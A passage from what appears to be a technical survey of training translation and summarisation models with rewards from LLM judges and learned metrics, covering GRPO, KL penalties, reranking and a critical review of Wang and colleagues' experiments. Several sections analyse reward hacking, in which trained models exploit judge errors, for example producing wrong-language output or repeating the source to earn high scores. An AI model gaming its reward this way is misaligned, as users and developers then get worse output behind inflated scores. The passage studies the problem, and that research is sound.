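The likelihood term keeps raising the probability of the human references, which limits how far the generator can drift towards odd outputs that the evaluator scores too highly. It also makes references necessary for training, even if the evaluator doesn't use them.

### Group relative policy optimisation

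Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the standard method for training language models on human preferences, uses a second network to estimate the baseline. This network is often about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which replaces the second network with the average reward of a group of samples. For rewards *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r*<sub>G</sub>, the advantage of output *k* is

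$$A_k=\frac{r_k-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, used GRPO to train translation models on a reward built around the learned metric MetricX. They give the objective for one input as

$$\frac1G\sum_{k=1}^{G}\min\Big(u_kA_k,\;\text{clip}(u_k,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_k\Big)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(P_\theta\,\|\,P_{\text{ref}})$$

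Here *u*<sub>k</sub> is the probability of output *k* under the current parameters divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. The clip function replaces *u*<sub>k</sub> with the nearest value between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, an output with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20%, and one with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. Clipping matters when training reuses the same samples for several updates. *DeepSeekMath* reports only one update per batch of samples, so *u*<sub>k</sub> is 1 and clipping has no effect.

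Clipping also does little to limit the total change, because every new batch starts from the latest policy. If each batch made one kind of output 20% more probable, that kind would grow from one in a thousand outputs to more than half in 35 batches. The last term of the objective, the KL penalty, limits the total change by penalising divergence from a fixed reference model, usually the generator before reinforcement learning.

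*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per input than PPO, because an output's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per input, and Liu, Ouyang and colleagues used 8.

### One step on four translations

Suppose the policy produces four translations of a sentence. One is complete and fluent, one is complete but clumsy, one is complete but has a poorly chosen word, and one is fluent but drops a clause. An accurate judge scores them 4, 3, 3 and 2. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

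Now suppose the judge misses the omission and gives the last translation a 5. The mean rises to 3.75 and the standard deviation to 0.83. The table shows one update with and without this error. For simplicity, it assumes that the policy can produce only these four outputs, that each starts at 25%, and that the update adds one eighth of each output's advantage to the logarithm of its relative weight.

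| Translation | Accurate score | Advantage | New probability | Judge's score | Advantage | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and fluent | 4 | 1.41 | 29.6% | 4 | 0.30 | 25.8% |
| Complete but clumsy | 3 | 0 | 24.8% | 3 | −0.90 | 22.2% |
| Complete, one poor word | 3 | 0 | 24.8% | 3 | −0.90 | 22.2% |
| Fluent, drops a clause | 2 | −1.41 | 20.8% | 5 | 1.51 | 29.9% |

With accurate scores, average quality rises from 3.00 to 3.09. With the mistaken score, the translation that drops a clause gains the most probability, and the best translation hardly gains any. The two adequate translations lose probability even though the judge scored them correctly, because the mistake raised the group's average. The judge's average score rises from 3.75 to 3.86, while average quality falls from 3.00 to 2.96.

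If the judge had overrated all four translations by the same amount, the advantages would not have changed.

### How GRPO weights inputs and lengths

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the scale of the differences between rewards doesn't affect the advantages. Rewards of 3.01, 3.00, 3.00 and 2.99 give the same advantages as 4, 3, 3 and 2. Distilled evaluators and expected scores can give slightly different values to equally good translations, and GRPO then makes a full-sized update based on noise.

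The division also gives extra weight to inputs on which the policy nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, gives the example of a group in which seven outputs agree and one differs. If the rewards are 0 or 1, the division multiplies each output's distance from the mean by 3.0 in that group, compared with 2 in a group that splits evenly.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies a second bias in the original version of GRPO, which divides each output's contribution by its length. A long output with a negative advantage receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one, so the policy can learn to make its bad outputs longer. Among good outputs, short ones are reinforced more strongly per token. The paper proposes Dr. GRPO, which removes both divisions and is identical to REINFORCE with the leave-one-out baseline, apart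 from a constant factor. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics problems, GRPO kept lengthening the answers after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this and substantially shortened the incorrect answers. A change in the length of summaries or translations during training may therefore come from the algorithm rather than the judge's preferences.

### What the KL penalty can and cannot do

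The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_\theta\,\|\,P_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y P_\theta(y\mid x)\log\frac{P_\theta(y\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The KL divergence between the policy and the reference model is 0 when the two give the same probabilities. Calculating it exactly would require a sum over all possible texts, which is infeasible, so GRPO estimates it from the samples. The estimate for each output is *v* − log *v* − 1, where *v* is the output's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. This is never negative, and its average over the policy's outputs equals the divergence. An output that is twice as probable under the policy as under the reference model has *v* = 0.5 and contributes 0.19.

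*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* explains that the penalty is useful with a learned reward model, which is trained on outputs similar to the reference model's and so scores more reliably when the policy stays close to that model. A program that checks whether an answer is correct works equally well on any output, so developers who train on such checks often drop the penalty. LLM judges are like learned reward models in that their scores are more reliable when the policy stays close to the reference model. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.01, and *DeepSeekMath* set it to 0.04.

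The policy that maximises the average reward minus the penalty has a known form:

$$P^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;P_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If β is 0.5, an extra point of reward multiplies an output's weight relative to the others by *e*², or about 7, though GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the exact figures. The factor is the same whether the point reflects a better translation or a mistake by the judge. The penalty discourages every change, including improvements. *DeepSeekMath* acknowledges that all these algorithms rely fully on the reward signal, and notes that about 20% of the annotations are incorrect even in PRM800K, a carefully annotated collection of mathematical reasoning steps.

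### Reranking

Reranking uses the scorer without training the generator. The model produces *N* candidates, and the system keeps the one with the highest score:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_{y\in\{y_1,\dots,y_N\}} r(x,y)$$

Wang and colleagues generate 50 candidates per input and rank them by a weighted sum of scores from several evaluators, such as one for accuracy and one for fluency. They choose the weights that maximise a reference-based metric on a validation set. The evaluators themselves have to be reference-free, because a new input has no reference. Reranking *N* candidates takes about *N* times as much compute per output while the system is in use, whereas a generator trained by reinforcement learning needs no more compute per output than before.

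The two approaches can also be combined. As a comparison for GRPO, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence, kept the one with the highest reward, and trained the model on these translations with the ordinary likelihood loss.

### Why optimisation selects for judge errors

Choosing outputs with high scores favours both good outputs and outputs that the judge has overrated. To quantify this with a simple model, let the judge's score be *J* = *Q* + *E*, where *Q* is an output's true quality and *E* is the judge's error. Suppose that, across the outputs a generator could produce for one input, *Q* and *E* are independent and normally distributed with mean 0. *Q* has variance 1, so quality is measured in standard deviations, and *E* has variance σ².

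If two variables are jointly normal with mean 0, the expected value of one given the other is their covariance divided by the variance of the known one, times its value. The covariance of *Q* and *J* is 1, because *E* is independent of *Q*, and the variance of *J* is 1 + σ². Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[Q\mid J=j]=\frac{j}{1+\sigma^2},\qquad \mathbb{E}[E\mid J=j]=\frac{\sigma^2 j}{1+\sigma^2}$$

The judge's error averages 0 over all outputs, but among outputs with a high score the average error is positive. With σ = 1, error makes up half of a high score on average.

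The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77. *J* has a standard deviation of √2 when σ = 1, so the highest-scoring of 16 outputs has an average score of 2.50 and an average quality of 1.25. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of samples.

| Samples | Average judge score of the chosen output | Its average true quality | Quality with a perfect judge |
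|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 50 | 3.18 | 1.59 | 2.25 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

At every sample size, the imperfect judge produces 71% of the gain of a perfect one. This share equals 1/√(1 + σ²), which is also the correlation between score and quality for a single input. Landesberg's results for four chatbot answers roughly fit this, with a correlation of 0.27 within prompts and 21% of the possible gain. The many ties in GPT-5's scores could explain part of the gap between these two figures.

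Training with a KL penalty splits the gain between *Q* and *E* in the same way. If the policy reaches the optimum given above, the average of *Q* rises by 1/β and the average of *E* by σ²/β. With σ = 1 and β = 0.5, the judge's score rises by 4 points, 2 of which are real gains.

In this model, stronger optimisation makes the judge's score overstate quality by more, but quality still rises. The model therefore can't explain the experiments, described in a later section, in which quality eventually falls while the reward keeps rising. In those experiments, at least one of the model's assumptions must be wrong. The errors may not be normally distributed, may depend on quality, or may grow as the policy changes.

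### Heavy-tailed errors and errors that depend on quality

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when extreme errors are more common than in a normal distribution. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of values above *t* falls more slowly than any exponential function of *t*. A very large sum of two heavy-tailed variables is probably due to one extreme value rather than two fairly large ones.

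Suppose the error is heavy-tailed, independent of quality, and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does. Kwa and colleagues prove, under slightly stricter technical conditions, that

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[Q\mid Q+E\ge t]=\mathbb{E}[Q]$$

Outputs with extremely high scores are then no better on average than outputs picked at random, because their scores come almost entirely from error. With normally distributed errors, by contrast, their average quality grows without limit as the score rises.

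A KL penalty doesn't prevent a generator from exploiting errors in the score. Suppose an error gives one in a million of the original model's outputs a reward above 1,000. A policy that produces such outputs once in a thousand times raises the average reward by about 1, with a KL divergence from the original model of only 0.006. If rewards followed a standard normal distribution, values above 1,000 would be so improbable that the same change would require a KL divergence of about 500. Kwa and colleagues show that when the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average reward at a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes, with no gain in quality.

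Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open-source reward models. The rewards of 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were approximately normal. An automated search for high-reward token sequences found nothing extreme. Using its best result 1% of the time would have increased the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35 from the original model. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't exclude rarer extremes. An LLM judge that awards one to five stars is safer in this respect, because its errors can't exceed four stars. Kwa and colleagues recommend bounded rewards as one way to rule out heavy tails.

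Even when a score is bounded, its errors can depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a judge that is right on average at every level of quality and makes only normal errors. It is noisy for outputs within one standard deviation of average quality and exact for all others. Nearly all the extremely high scores then go to mediocre outputs. The paper gives the average quality of these outputs as 0 in the limit of strong selection. It should approach 1, the upper end of the noisy range, but either way stronger selection soon stops helping. Kwa and colleagues think that this kind of dependence, not heavy tails, explains the falls in quality that earlier experiments found. Such dependence is easy to imagine in an LLM judge, since a translation that drops a difficult clause may read more smoothly and so get a higher fluency score.

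### Reranking and training reach different outputs

Reranking can only choose among outputs the model already produces, so with *N* candidates it can make any output at most *N* times as probable. If the model produces a translation once in a million attempts, choosing the best of 50 will return it at most once in 20,000, even if the judge gives it the highest possible score.

Training has no such limit, because each round samples from the policy that the previous round changed. Outputs that were once very rare can become common, and then variations on them appear among the samples. This can help. *DeepSeekMath* compared training on correct answers sampled from the initial model with training on those sampled from the current one. Both did about equally well early on, but sampling from the current model was clearly better later. A program could verify the final answers in that test, so the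 verdicts did not become less reliable as the model moved further from the initial one.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always go beyond what the initial model could do. In *DeepSeekMath*, it raised the accuracy of a majority vote among several answers, but not the chance that at least one of them was correct. The training mostly made the model more consistent in giving correct answers it could already produce. The paper suggests that its choice of training questions and its simple sampling method may be partly responsible.

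Training a model further against a fallible scorer can make the scores less reliable. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues give an example in which the learned metric xCOMET, used without a reference, gave 97.9 out of 100 to a Korean translation when the task called for Chinese. A reranker could choose such a translation only if the model had already produced it, whereas training could make the model produce the wrong language regularly. When they trained models on such scores alone, the models ended up repeating the source sentence in some language directions. In the normal model, σ may grow during training because the policy moves towards text on which nobody has tested the judge. If σ rises from 1 to 3, the share of a high score that reflects true quality falls from half to a tenth.

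## The first direct test: translation, style transfer and summarisation

Wang and colleagues tested whether text improves when a generator is optimised for the scores of their distilled evaluators, which they had trained on ChatGPT's star ratings. They trained generators and reranked their outputs for translation, style transfer and summarisation, then scored the results with several automatic measures. People also rated some of the translations. In most translation experiments, BLEU fell while COMET, ChatGPT's scores and the human ratings rose.

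### Generators, datasets and decoding

The generators were small even for their time. For translation and summarisation, Wang and colleagues trained the base version of the Transformer, a 2017 design with about 65 million parameters. For style transfer they fine-tuned BART base, a pretrained model about twice that size.

| Task | Dataset | Training pairs | Test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | IWSLT'14 (talks) | 160,239 | 6,750 |
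| English to German | WMT'14 (news) | 3,896,364 | 3,003 |
| Informal to formal English | GYAFC, entertainment and music | 52,595 | 1,416 |
| Informal to formal English | GYAFC, family and relationships | 51,967 | 1,332 |
| News summarisation | CNN/DM | 287,113 | 11,490 |

The baseline is each generator after maximum-likelihood training on the references. Reinforcement learning then started from this baseline, with five samples per input. The reward came from a single evaluator that covered several criteria, which for translation were meaning and grammar. Both the baseline and the generators trained further with reinforcement learning produced their test outputs by beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step and returns the most probable complete text it finds.

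For reranking, the generator instead produced 50 candidates by top-*k* sampling. Wang and colleagues reranked candidates from the trained generators with the same reference-free evaluator that had supplied the reward. They also tried reranking without reinforcement learning, using a weighted sum of scores from several single-criterion evaluators.

ChatGPT graded the final outputs both with and without a reference. Its ratings are rescaled from 1–5 stars to 0–100, so a difference of 25 points equals one star.

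### Translation: BLEU falls while the other scores rise

The table shows the results with the larger, 355M evaluator. COMET-20 is an earlier version of COMET-22 and uses a different scale.

| System | BLEU | COMET-20 | COMET-22 | ChatGPT | ChatGPT with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **German to English** | | | | | |
| Baseline | 34.57 | 37.07 | 79.32 | 75.03 | 65.61 |
| Training, reference-based reward | 34.73 | 38.06 | 79.55 | 75.76 | 66.16 |
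| Training, reference-free reward | 33.46 | 38.02 | 79.56 | 75.64 | 66.23 |
| Training and reranking | 28.97 | 44.53 | 81.71 | 78.53 | 68.19 |
| Reranking only | 28.90 | 44.37 | 81.61 | 78.32 | 67.70 |
| **English to German** | | | | | |
| Baseline | 27.26 | 49.79 | 83.36 | 91.32 | 68.13 |
| Training, reference-based reward | 27.34 | 51.35 | 83.96 | 91.83 | 69.38 |
| Training, reference-free reward | 26.00 | 51.01 | 83.67 | 92.12 | 69.26 |
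| Training and reranking | 21.65 | 52.97 | 85.25 | 93.55 | 70.83 |
| Reranking only | 20.72 | 51.74 | 84.67 | 93.21 | 70.57 |

Training alone changed little. With the reference-based reward, BLEU for German to English rose by 0.16 points and ChatGPT's score by 0.73 points, or about 0.03 stars. With the reference-free reward, BLEU fell by 1.11 points. The reference-based reward probably preserved BLEU better because its evaluator can reward wording close to the reference.

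Training and reranking together lowered BLEU by 5.6 points in both translation directions. For German to English, COMET-20 rose by 7.46 points and ChatGPT's score by 3.50. Reranking accounts for nearly all of this, since COMET-20 reached 44.37 with reranking alone. Training contributed more for English to German, where COMET-20 rose by 1.22 points with training alone, 1.95 with reranking alone and 3.18 with both.

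The abstract claims substantial improvements "as evaluated by both commonly used metrics and ChatGPT". This is true of COMET but not of BLEU, the most commonly used metric. The paper reports sixteen trained or reranked translation systems, including those that used smaller evaluators. Both versions of COMET and both ChatGPT scores rose in all sixteen, but BLEU rose in only two. The 2023 version of the paper highlighted gains of "+0.16 BLEU and +7.46 COMET", but these came from different systems, and the system with the COMET gain lost 5.60 BLEU points. The 2025 version replaces the BLEU gain with a gain of 3.50 ChatGPT points, which came from the same system as the COMET gain.

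In the 2023 version, Wang and colleagues acknowledged that BLEU and ROUGE fell and attributed this to the metrics' low correlation with human judgements. The 2025 version omits this explanation. Low correlation could explain why BLEU fails to rise when translations improve, but a consistent fall of more than five points needs some further cause. The reference-free evaluators also correlated weakly with human judgements. On single translations from English to German, the Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.22 for BLEU and 0.27 for the larger reference-free evaluator. The larger evaluator was further ahead from English to Russian (0.35 against 0.19) and from Chinese to English (0.36 against 0.20).

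The rising scores are not fully independent evidence either. ChatGPT labelled the evaluator's training data and then graded the systems that the evaluator had helped improve. COMET is more independent because it was trained on human ratings, but it shares its architecture and underlying language model, XLM-RoBERTa, with the translation evaluators.

The published examples from the trained and reranked system are mixed. In one, the baseline had translated "advantages and risks" as "benefits and benefits", and the new system restored "risks". In another, the German sentence describes Socrates' belief in a demon that told him wisdom from afar. The baseline translated the word for "demon" as "demonstration", and the new system translated it as "blip". A third example is a German translation presented as an improvement because it contains *angetan* ("fond of"), the word used in the reference. But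 its main clause has no finite verb, even though the evaluator's criteria included grammar.

### Style transfer: higher scores, fewer formal sentences

The style-transfer task was to rewrite informal sentences from Yahoo Answers in formal English. Wang and colleagues used a separate classifier to check how many outputs were formal. The table again shows results with the larger evaluators, and it lists the reference-free ChatGPT scores.

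| System | Entertainment: formal | BLEU | ChatGPT | Family: formal | BLEU | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84.46% | 71.98 | 56.18 | 85.96% | 73.97 | 58.01 |
| Training, reference-based reward | 86.09% | 70.87 | 56.83 | 86.89% | 74.05 | 58.34 |
| Training, reference-free reward | 85.95% | 70.63 | 56.90 | 87.01% | 73.88 | 59.30 |
| Training and reranking | 74.44% | 66.15 | 57.87 | 77.70% | 69.52 | 59.32 |
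| Reranking only | 79.03% | 65.68 | 57.56 | 78.75% | 68.31 | 58.73 |

Training alone raised the share of formal outputs by one or two percentage points. With reranking as well, it fell by ten points in the entertainment domain, or about 140 of the 1,416 test sentences. ChatGPT still gave these reranked outputs its highest average score, although its prompt listed formality alongside meaning and fluency. BLEURT, the learned metric for this task, hardly changed, falling from 73.99 to 73.83 for entertainment and rising from 73.33 to 73.69 for family.

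The drop in formality is a more serious warning than the fall in BLEU for translation, because a correct paraphrase can lower BLEU, but a sentence that stays informal has failed at the task. The classifier may be less accurate on reranked outputs, and ChatGPT may have given more weight to gains in meaning or fluency than to formality. Human ratings could have settled this, but Wang and colleagues collected none for style transfer. They describe the results as a substantial improvement and do not discuss the drop.

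### Summarisation: an unexplained jump

For summaries, training barely changed ROUGE, and reranking lowered it. The table gives results with the larger evaluators, as printed in the 2025 version. The 2023 version swaps the ROUGE scores for the smaller and larger reference-based evaluators, and those scores differ by at most 0.17 points.

| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | ChatGPT | ChatGPT with reference |
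|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40.26 | 17.85 | 37.06 | 73.68 | 72.29 |
| Training, reference-based reward | 40.49 | 17.91 | 37.18 | 73.77 | 75.45 |
| Training, reference-free reward | 40.31 | 17.88 | 37.11 | 73.84 | 75.12 |
| Training and reranking | 39.04 | 15.83 | 35.95 | 74.42 | 75.78 |
| Reranking only | 39.09 | 15.88 | 35.99 | 74.01 | 75.65 |

After training with the reference-free reward, the summaries' ChatGPT score rose by 0.16 points without a reference and by 2.83 with one. The reference-based score rose by between 2.7 and 3.5 points for all eight trained or reranked systems. It is hard to see how training could improve summaries so much relative to the references while ROUGE and the reference-free score barely changed. A difference in how or when ChatGPT graded the baseline could also produce such a jump. Wang and colleagues do not comment on the jump, and they report no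 learned metric, factual check or human rating for the summaries.

### Did the evaluator or the candidate pool lower BLEU?

The reranked systems differ from the baseline in two ways. An evaluator chose their outputs, and the candidates were top-*k* samples instead of the output of beam search. Sampling sometimes picks less probable words, so a sampled translation usually has a lower BLEU score than one from beam search, even before an evaluator chooses among the candidates.

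A simple control would separate the two effects. Let *B*<sub>beam</sub> be a generator's BLEU with beam search, *B*<sub>1</sub> its BLEU when the system picks one of the 50 samples at random, and *B*<sub>50</sub> its BLEU when the evaluator picks. Then

$$B_{50}-B_{\text{beam}}=\underbrace{(B_1-B_{\text{beam}})}_{\text{candidate pool}}+\underbrace{(B_{50}-B_1)}_{\text{evaluator's choice}}$$

For the German-to-English generator trained with the larger reference-free evaluator, the total change in BLEU is 28.97 − 33.46, or −4.49. Wang and colleagues do not report *B*<sub>1</sub>. If it was 25, the pool lowered BLEU by 8.46 points and the evaluator raised it by 3.97. If it was 31, the pool lowered BLEU by 2.46 points and the evaluator lowered it by another 2.03. The paper also doesn't report results for reranking beam search candidates, which would have been another useful control.

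Training with the reference-free reward lowered BLEU by 1.11 points for German to English and 1.26 for English to German. Both the baseline and trained generators used beam search, so sampling at test time can't explain these smaller falls.

When the evaluators reranked samples from the same untrained baseline, the larger ones chose translations with higher COMET scores than the smaller ones did, and also higher BLEU (28.90 against 28.03 for German to English, and 20.72 against 18.96 for English to German). Choosing better translations therefore doesn't necessarily lower BLEU. This suggests that the pool caused much of the fall, though such a rough comparison can't show how much.

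*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022), whose reranking method Wang and colleagues adapted, compared different candidate pools. Most of the ranking methods did much worse than the baseline, ordinary beam search, when the candidates came from unrestricted sampling. With candidates from beam search or nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens, the same methods roughly matched or exceeded the baseline on BLEU and greatly exceeded it on COMET. With the larger generators, BLEU fell as the number of candidates grew, which suggests that the selection step can also lower BLEU.

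The pool also affects quality as people judge it. *Epsilon Sampling Rocks* (2023) varied how candidates were sampled but always selected among them by minimum Bayes risk decoding, which chooses the candidate most similar, on average, to the others. In human evaluations of four language pairs, epsilon sampling, which excludes tokens below a small probability threshold, led to significantly better translations than the other sampling methods, including top-*k*. In *When is more search useful?*, Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) measured how much a larger pool helps. With a 2-billion-parameter translation model, a pool of 128 candidates was enough for about 60% of sentences to achieve at least 95% of the gain available from 1,024. Many sentences would therefore probably gain from more than the 50 candidates that Wang and colleagues used.

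The translations could have improved even if the evaluator's choices lowered BLEU. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) used BLEURT for minimum Bayes risk decoding and found significant improvements in human evaluations, although the resulting translations had lower BLEU scores than those from beam search.

### What the human raters found

Wang and colleagues had annotators rate translations of 200 German sentences of 3 to 25 tokens from the IWSLT'14 test set. The baseline averaged 3.755 on a scale from 1 to 5. Training with the larger evaluator raised the average to 3.830 when the reward used reference translations and 3.825 when it did not. Training and reranking together reached 3.916, and reranking alone with several evaluators reached 3.930.

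All eight trained or reranked systems scored above the baseline, but Wang and colleagues do not report the number of annotators or a significance test. As a rough guide, if the difference between two systems' ratings for the same sentence had a standard deviation of 1, the average difference over 200 sentences would have a standard error of 0.07 and a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.14. The interval would then narrowly exclude zero for the best reranked systems, which gained 0.161 and 0.175, but would include zero for the gains from training alone, which were between 0.050 and 0.075.

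The difference of 0.014 between the two best systems is far too small to interpret. Wang and colleagues nevertheless suggest that reinforcement learning followed by reranking with a single evaluator may have overfitted to that evaluator. This is plausible, because all five automatic scores favoured that system and the raters did not, but the ratings can't confirm it.

Across the nine systems, the human ratings have a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with COMET-20, 0.92 with ChatGPT's reference-based score, 0.73 with its reference-free score and −0.65 with BLEU. The BLEU correlation is negative because the reranked systems had much lower BLEU and higher ratings than the systems that used beam search. Within each group the correlation is positive, at 0.3 for the five beam-search systems and 0.6 for the four reranked systems. These groups are tiny, but there is no sign in them that a higher BLEU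 score means a worse translation when the decoding method stays the same.

The ratings also allow a check for reward hacking. If the system had mainly exploited errors that the evaluator learned from ChatGPT, ChatGPT's score should have risen more than the human rating. With training and reranking together, ChatGPT's score rose by 0.14 stars without a reference and 0.10 with one, while the human rating rose by 0.16. The comparison is rough, because ChatGPT graded the whole test set and the two scales have different descriptions, but it shows no obvious reward hacking. The optimisation was also fairly weak, with only five samples per input in training and 50 candidates in reranking.

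The rating scale has gaps. A 5 means the translation is complete, fluent and grammatical, a 4 means it is complete and fluent but has grammatical errors, and a 3 means it is fluent but has grammatical errors and lacks some of the meaning. A fluent, grammatical translation that drops a clause fits none of these, so annotators may have disagreed about how to rate this kind of error, which a judge might miss. The short sentences also gave the systems fewer chances to leave something out.

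### Changing only the reward

The most informative experiment for this question trained the German-to-English generator by reinforcement learning with five reference-based rewards. All five trained systems could use beam search, so the candidate pool does not complicate the comparison. The table also includes the baseline.

| Reward | BLEU | COMET-20 | COMET-22 | ChatGPT with reference | Human rating |
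|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 34.57 | 37.07 | 79.32 | 65.61 | 3.755 |
| ChatGPT | 34.12 | 38.33 | 79.69 | 66.41 | 3.87 |
| Distilled evaluator, 355M | 34.73 | 38.06 | 79.55 | 66.16 | 3.83 |
| COMET-22 | 32.78 | 37.93 | 79.65 | 65.37 | 3.78 |
| COMET-20 | 32.29 | 38.52 | 79.42 | 65.28 | 3.75 |
| BLEU | 34.91 | 37.67 | 78.40 | 64.80 | 3.69 |

Using BLEU as the reward gave the highest BLEU score but the lowest human rating, slightly below the baseline. Additional training alone was therefore not enough to raise the ratings, and the choice of reward seems to have mattered. Using ChatGPT as the reward gave the highest human rating, 3.87. Its distilled evaluator came close at 3.83, a difference of one rating point for every 25 sentences, which suggests that distillation lost little of the benefit. These differences are as small as the earlier ones and were not tested for statistical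 significance either.

The distilled evaluator came second on BLEU, behind the system trained on BLEU. It came third on COMET-20 and COMET-22, behind the system trained on each metric and the system trained with ChatGPT, although Wang and colleagues say it came second on both. On COMET-22, the system trained with ChatGPT scored slightly higher than the system trained to maximise that metric.

COMET-20 shows how a metric can become less reliable once it is used as the reward. It ranks the system trained on COMET-20 first, whereas the human raters put that system fourth, with no improvement over the baseline. It ranks the other four trained systems in the same order as the raters. COMET-22 also matches the raters' order for the other four systems but places the system trained on it one rank too high. In this small test, ChatGPT's ranking of all five systems matches the raters', including first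 place for the system trained on ChatGPT's scores.

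## Later systems trained on LLM-judge rewards

Wang and colleagues trained small generators that could each do only one task. Later studies apply judge rewards to LLMs with billions of parameters, which can already translate or summarise before reinforcement learning begins. A model's performance before reinforcement learning therefore affects how large the gains look, and even whether BLEU rises or falls.

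The best-known early result comes from summarisation. In *RLAIF* (2023), Lee and colleagues had an LLM choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, trained a reward model on these choices, and used that model to train a summariser. Human evaluators preferred its summaries to those of a supervised baseline 71% of the time. A summariser trained on human preferences beat the same baseline 73% of the time, and the two summarisers tied in a direct comparison. Both wrote longer summaries than the baseline, but both still beat it after Lee and colleagues controlled for length.

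Translation studies since then have relied mainly on automatic scores. *SSR-Zero* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) took its reward from the model being trained, the open model Qwen2.5-7B, which produced 16 translations of each sentence and scored them itself. *MT-R1-Zero* (Feng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) trained the same model with the learned metric COMETKiwi as the reward and no LLM judge. *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) ranked several translations together. *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used both COMET and an LLM judge to train SRAT, a translator that can look up information. All four studies use GRPO.

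| System | Starting model | Reward | Main tests | Measures outside the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSR-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | The model's own score from 0 to 100 | Chinese–English: WMT23, WMT24, FLORES-200 | COMETKiwi-XXL, XCOMET-XXL |
| MT-R1-Zero | Qwen2.5-3B and 7B | COMETKiwi, with or without BLEU | Chinese–English: WMT23, WMT24 | XCOMET-XL, and BLEU where the reward omits it |
| GRRM | Qwen2.5-7B after supervised training | Scores from a model that ranks groups | WMT23, WMT24++, Seed-X-Challenge | BLEURT, MetricX-24, several LLM judges |
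| SRAT | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Half COMET, half LLM judge | Idioms, encyclopedic text, subtitles | BLEU, two further LLM judges, human ratings |

### How the starting model affects the gains

Yang, Zheng and colleagues averaged scores from COMETKiwi and XCOMET, neither of which was part of the reward, over three test sets. Training raised the average from 73.97 to 87.37 for Chinese to English and from 75.29 to 86.39 for English to Chinese. However, the starting model had not been trained to follow instructions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the version with that training, averages 85.19 and 81.82. Instruction tuning alone therefore achieves 84% of the improvement for Chinese to English and 59% for English to Chinese.

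Much of what SSR-Zero learned was probably to produce a single translation in the right language and add nothing else. The judge prompt calls for a score of 0 if an output fails any of these requirements.

Modest gains over the instruction-tuned model also appeared under a held-out judge, one whose scores never serve as the reward. Yang, Cheng and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to evaluate SSR-X-Zero, a variant of SSR-Zero that adds COMET to its reward. SSR-X-Zero scored 88.67 from Chinese to English, against 88.49 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 83.78 from English to Chinese, against 80.51. Its BLEURT scores were 1.0 and 6.2 points higher, respectively.

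Because the judge and the translator are the same model, the judge changes with every update. It would do no harm if scores rose equally for all translations, but if the judge starts to score its own typical mistakes too highly, the reward can't reveal this. For English to Chinese, COMET and COMETKiwi worked better as rewards than self-judging, although the evaluation metrics belong to the same family and may score models trained on these rewards too highly. Combining the model's own score with COMET gave the best results in both directions.

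Yang, Zheng and colleagues report their most surprising result for English to Kazakh, where the COMETKiwi score rose from 16.26 to 79.05 after training on a few thousand sentences. For English to Gujarati, it rose only from 15.01 to 23.47. COMETKiwi's input does not specify the target language, and a related metric gave a near-perfect score to a translation in the wrong language (described in an earlier section). The output language therefore needs to be checked before the higher score can count as evidence of better Kazakh translation.

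MT-R1-Zero shows how the starting model affects BLEU. The table gives the English-to-Chinese results.

| Model and reward | BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before training | 15.90 | 52.05 | 67.13 |
| 3B, COMETKiwi | 24.32 | 69.75 | 76.92 |
| 3B, COMETKiwi and BLEU | 36.27 | 65.05 | 72.10 |
| 7B, before training | 31.14 | 63.38 | 69.83 |
| 7B, COMETKiwi | 23.07 | 72.07 | 79.37 |
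| 7B, COMETKiwi and BLEU | 40.97 | 69.43 | 76.36 |

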